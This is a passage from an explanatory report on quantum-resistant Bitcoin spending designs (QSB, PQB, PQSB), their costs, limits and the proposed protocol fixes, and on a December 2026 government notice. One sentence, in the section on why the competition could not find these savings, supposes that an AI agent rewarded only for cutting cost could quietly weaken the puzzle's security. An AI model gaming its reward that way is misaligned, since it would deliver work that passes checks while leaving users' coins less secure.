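The published figures measure different things. QSB's figure is probably the average cost of all its searches, PQB's is an estimate for one payment, and PQSB's are times for particular runs.

| Design | Cost or time | Hardware | What the figure covers | Security once the payment is visible | Route to a miner | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSB after the competition | Under $67 | GPU model not named | Probably the average computing for three searches | 118 bits | Direct | None known |
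| PQB | About $3 | One RTX 4090 for eight hours | Estimated computing for one payment | 128 bits | Direct | None |
| PQSB, faster version | 17 seconds | M3 MacBook Pro | Puzzle only, average of five runs on a local test network | 124 bits | Direct | None |
| PQSB, standard version | 147 seconds | RTX 5090 | One mainnet payment | 88 bits | Ordinary network | None |

The security levels are each team's own figures and assume that the attacker can forge elliptic-curve signatures but uses ordinary computers to search for hashes. Outsiders have had eight months to look for an easier attack on Levy's design, but the two newer designs have been public for only a few days.

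On these figures, the faster version of PQSB is the most attractive for an owner willing to use Slipstream. Its claimed security is slightly higher than QSB's, and the search takes less than a minute on a laptop. The standard version is easier to use because it doesn't depend on a cooperative miner. But neither is ready for real savings. The demonstration software stores its secrets in plain text, and Espresso warns users, "Do not trust it with coins you cannot afford to lose." Stone found no published review by an outside expert. Espresso has a commercial interest in the method because it is developing quantum-resistant "Bunker Mode" accounts for wallets and custodians.

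### Why the competition could not find these savings

The competition and the newer projects addressed different problems. If an entrant had replaced QSB's puzzle with an easier one, the software would have been for a different kind of transaction, and the evaluator presumably would have rejected it. The competition's smaller saving therefore doesn't show that the agents lacked ideas. Entrants in ECDSA.Fail had more freedom because they could redesign the circuit as long as it still added points on the curve correctly.

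News accounts of PQB and PQSB credit the people and companies involved but don't mention AI. The teams may still have used it, since programmers routinely use coding agents. Without a disclosure from either team, the two projects can't show whether people working without AI are better than agents at finding new designs.

An automatic contest for new designs would also be harder to run. Faster QSB software produces the same kind of transaction, so the security argument doesn't change and a program can check the solutions. A new design needs a new argument that no easier attack exists. An agent rewarded only for reducing cost could weaken the puzzle. Organisers could set a minimum number of bits, but somebody would still have to check that the entrant had counted them correctly and hadn't missed a way around the script.

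Some of the competition's programming techniques might help the newer designs, particularly PQB, which also needs hours of GPU work. But they would save much less money. Another 79% cut would reduce PQB's computing cost by about $2.40, while miners' fees would remain at about $12. The same cut would save about three cents on PQSB's standard version.

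## What cheaper transactions do and do not protect

An owner who locks coins in a QSB script pays only a miner's fee, about $18 in StarkWare's experiment. The expensive search comes later, when the owner spends the coins, and the competition reduced only that later cost. The script can't offer a cheaper way to spend by also accepting an ordinary signature, because a quantum attacker could forge one. The owner therefore has to pay for the search even if no quantum computer ever appears.

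### Who could use QSB

QSB best suits someone whose public key is still hidden and who can move the coins before an attack is possible. Their coins are safe until they spend them. QSB lets them spend safely if a quantum computer arrives before Bitcoin adopts new signatures.

The lower price mostly helps people with smaller holdings. Including both miners' fees, the cost fell from about $341 to $88. Someone willing to spend 1% of their holding on protection would have needed about $34,000 in bitcoin before the competition, and would now need about $9,000. An owner with $1 million would hardly notice the difference, and has more reason to worry about a flaw in the script than about a few hundred dollars of computing.

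Owners of coins with exposed keys can also move them into QSB now, but moving them to a fresh address that hides the key removes the immediate exposure for an ordinary fee. QSB adds protection only for the next payment after that. Neither move is safe once an attacker can break keys.

Cheaper transactions do not protect lost coins, because nobody can sign the transaction that would move them. These may include the early coins of Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, which Gizmodo describes as an extraordinary potential prize for whoever builds a capable quantum computer.

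QSB is also a poor fit for everyday payments. Few purchases justify $67 of computing, and a shop won't want to wait hours for the computation to finish. Espresso's PQSB is a better fit because its searches take seconds or minutes, but each of its vaults still allows only one payment.

### Practical limits

A QSB owner depends on a miner twice, once to lock the coins and again to spend them. If MARA closed Slipstream after the coins were locked and no other miner would take the spending transaction, the coins would be stuck. PQB and the faster version of PQSB have the same problem when spending, but ordinary nodes relay transactions that use the standard version of PQSB.

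The secrets in a QSB script are safe to use for only one payment. According to The Defiant, the software uses HORS, a relative of Lamport's scheme in which the message determines which secrets the owner reveals. Suppose each selection has eight positions, as in Linus's example, and the owner signs two different transactions with the same secrets. A thief might then know 16 secrets in each pool, enough to make 12,870 different selections of eight. Having that many to try in both digest rounds would reduce the thief's work by about 27 bits, from 118 to about 91. The reduction would be greater if QSB's selections are larger than eight.

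Keeping part of the money under QSB is also awkward, because the change needs a new locking script of nearly 10,000 bytes and another search when the owner spends it. The payment then has two outputs, so two other inputs have to come before the QSB coins. If those inputs use ordinary signatures, a quantum attacker who sees the payment has two ways to block it.

Ordinary wallets can often speed up a slow payment by replacing it with one that pays a higher fee. A QSB owner who did this would have to repeat all three searches and reveal a second set of secrets. The recipient could instead spend the incoming coins immediately with a large fee, which gives a miner a reason to confirm both transactions. But if the coins went to an ordinary address, spending them would reveal the address's key. Coinlabs explicitly reports the limit on changing the fee only for PQB, but it also follows from QSB's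 design.

Fireblocks and Espresso give the clearest warnings about unaudited code, and those warnings apply to their own designs. QSB has no known audit either.

### If many holders tried at once

QSB's first bottleneck would be locking the coins, which owners need to do before an attack is possible. A million locking transactions the size of StarkWare's would fill every block for ten weeks. If they all depended on one mining pool with 5% of the network's computing power, they would take nearly four years.

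In a rush to lock coins, users would bid against one another for block space, and no transaction would get through at the three satoshis per byte that StarkWare paid in July. At 100 satoshis per byte, which Bitcoin fees have exceeded in past rushes, each locking transaction would cost about $500 at early December's bitcoin price. The competition's savings would make little difference. Every full node would also have to store the scripts until the owners spent their coins, which would take about 10 gigabytes for a million people.

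Spending takes less space, so the same million people could get their coins out in about nine days if miners included nothing else. But each person would need 650 GPU-hours, so together they would need about three million GPUs of the kind StarkWare's figures are based on, running for all nine days. That much demand would drive up rental prices. PQSB's standard version would ease both problems, but its transactions would still compete with all other Bitcoin traffic.

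### The proposed permanent fixes

StarkWare presents QSB as a last resort. As QRL quotes it, Levy's paper ends by calling for continued work on a better solution "through protocol-level changes". A soft fork could provide quantum-safe signatures that every node checks and relays, without hours of searching.

Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP) 360 is one part of such a fix. It would add a type of address called Pay-to-Merkle-Root, which works much like Taproot but removes the option of spending directly with a visible key. The address contains only a hash that commits to one or more scripts. StarkWare announced in February 2026 that the proposal had entered the official BIP repository. That gives developers a numbered draft to discuss, but it doesn't mean that Bitcoin has adopted the proposal. Isabel Foxen Duke, who co-wrote it, led StarkWare's Bitcoin growth work at the time and now heads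 the MARA Foundation.

BIP 360 would make coins at the new addresses safer while they are unspent, but it doesn't add a post-quantum signature. Until a further upgrade, spending those coins would normally reveal an elliptic-curve key. BIP 360 alone would therefore not replace QSB, which protects the payment itself.

SHRINCS+, a hash-based signature scheme, could fill that gap, and developers expect a formal proposal in 2027. An earlier scheme, SHRINCS, which the cryptographer Jonas Nick described in December 2025, gives an idea of the size. Its signatures start at 324 bytes, about five times the length of a Taproot signature, if the wallet remembers which one-time keys it has used. A wallet that has lost track can still sign, but with a much longer signature. Either kind of signature would be much smaller than QSB's two transactions, which total 11,528 bytes.

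BIP 361 addresses the coins that nobody moves. Jameson Lopp and colleagues circulated the plan in July 2025, before it had a number. In that version, nodes would stop accepting payments to old, vulnerable address types about three years after a quantum-resistant alternative became available. About two years later, they would reject the old signatures, which would freeze any coins still relying on them.

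Opponents of a freeze object that it would take money from people who had done nothing wrong. An owner might be in prison, or might have died without the heirs finding the keys. Many holders also value Bitcoin because no majority can invalidate somebody's coins, and one freeze, even if justified, would make the next easier to propose. Supporters answer that without a freeze, whoever builds the first capable quantum computer could take the coins. The roughly 2.3 million dormant bitcoin that Gershteyn and Alber identified were worth about $117 billion in early December, and a thief who sold them quickly could badly push down the price for other holders.

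Matt Corallo, a long-standing Bitcoin developer, wants to make this choice less pressing by getting as many coins as possible to safety first. Gizmodo quotes his aim of reducing the chance that the community "feels the need to fork to burn coins". He has also described a later soft fork that would disable vulnerable ways of spending once the threat became serious enough.

A freeze could also affect QSB users. QSB's protection comes from hashes, but it still runs Bitcoin's elliptic-curve signature check, so a rule that rejected all elliptic-curve signatures would make QSB coins unspendable unless it included an exception. PQB and PQSB would have the same problem because they also need an ordinary signature. Anyone who uses these designs while waiting for a permanent fix should expect to move their coins again before a freeze takes effect.

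### The case for optional protection now

According to The Block, Ben-Sasson argues for acting now because cryptocurrency holders are behaving like passengers on the Titanic and need more lifeboats. An owner needs only a miner's cooperation to use QSB, whereas a soft fork needs broad agreement. Someone who fears an early quantum computer therefore doesn't have to persuade the many people who think the danger is far off. Michael Saylor of Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, has argued that a serious threat is probably more than a decade away.

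Critics don't deny that QSB might help a few people. QRL's Kearney accepts that it is ingenious, but argues that an emergency procedure doesn't remove the need for the real upgrade. Having such a procedure could make the upgrade seem less urgent, but there is little sign of that so far. In July, a month before the live transaction, Coinbase, BlackRock, Strategy and other companies pledged $15 million over three years for Bitcoin security research, with post-quantum cryptography as its first subject, and work on the upgrade sped up in December.

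Optional protection is worth having for someone who has a large holding, can use experimental software and has reason to think they may need to spend during the gap before a soft fork. Most other holders are probably more likely at the moment to lose coins to a mistake or an undiscovered flaw than to a quantum computer, and a cheaper search does not reduce the risk from mistakes or flaws.

### The December notice

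The US government's notice of 2 December 2026 about AI companies' cryptographic discoveries gave Bitcoin holders a new reason to worry. It was a joint statement by ONCD (national cyber policy), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (defence of civilian networks). They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography and named no algorithm or currency.

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, distinguish this statement from the NSA's advisory of the same day. The agency urged those who own, run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption, and its advice wasn't about Bitcoin.

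Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) added on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

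None of this shows whether Bitcoin's curve is affected. If it is, QSB would become more useful, because it is designed for the case where an attacker can forge elliptic-curve signatures, whether with a quantum computer or with a mathematical shortcut on ordinary chips. But owners would have less time to move their coins than forecasts of quantum hardware suggest.

The companies' reassurance about NIST's standards is also encouraging for hash-based designs, since one of those standards relies on hash functions such as SHA-256. The reassurance doesn't strictly extend to QSB, whose puzzles use RIPEMD-160, an older hash function that the standards don't use. There is no public evidence of a new weakness in RIPEMD-160.

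Bitcoin's developers reacted quickly. On 3 December, Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues (2026) announced in *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority. The nine signatories, including Corallo and Nick, plan to draft proposals by the end of January 2027 for a signature scheme, its use in Script and at least one new output type. They wrote that they were "not aware of any concrete attacks" and had no inside information. Nobody has publicly shown that they can break Bitcoin's signatures.

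If the proposed new signatures took as long as Taproot to go from proposal to activation, they would arrive in late 2030. A visible emergency might speed up agreement, but wallets, exchanges and owners would still have to switch to them. Until then, QSB and its successors are the available ways to make a payment that doesn't depend on elliptic curves alone.

*Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell by more than 10% on 3 December to under $51,000, its lowest since August 2024. CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* also links the fall to the NSA's warning. The Bernstein analyst Gautam Chhugani called the price a "prediction market" on whether the upgrade will arrive before quantum computers do. But the price is a less reliable forecast than that suggests, since bitcoin had already been falling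 for much of the year before the warning.

Tangermann quotes a Coinbase post saying that new research "does not affect the signatures Bitcoin or Ethereum use today", but that assessment doesn't cover the weaknesses described in the notice. Coinbase wrote the post before the notice, about Anthropic's papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are unrelated to those papers.

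The notice clearly increased interest in protecting bitcoin, but there is no sign yet that more people are using QSB. The notice also can't have prompted the newer designs. Fireblocks published PQB the day before it, and Espresso announced PQSB two days after it but must have started work much earlier.
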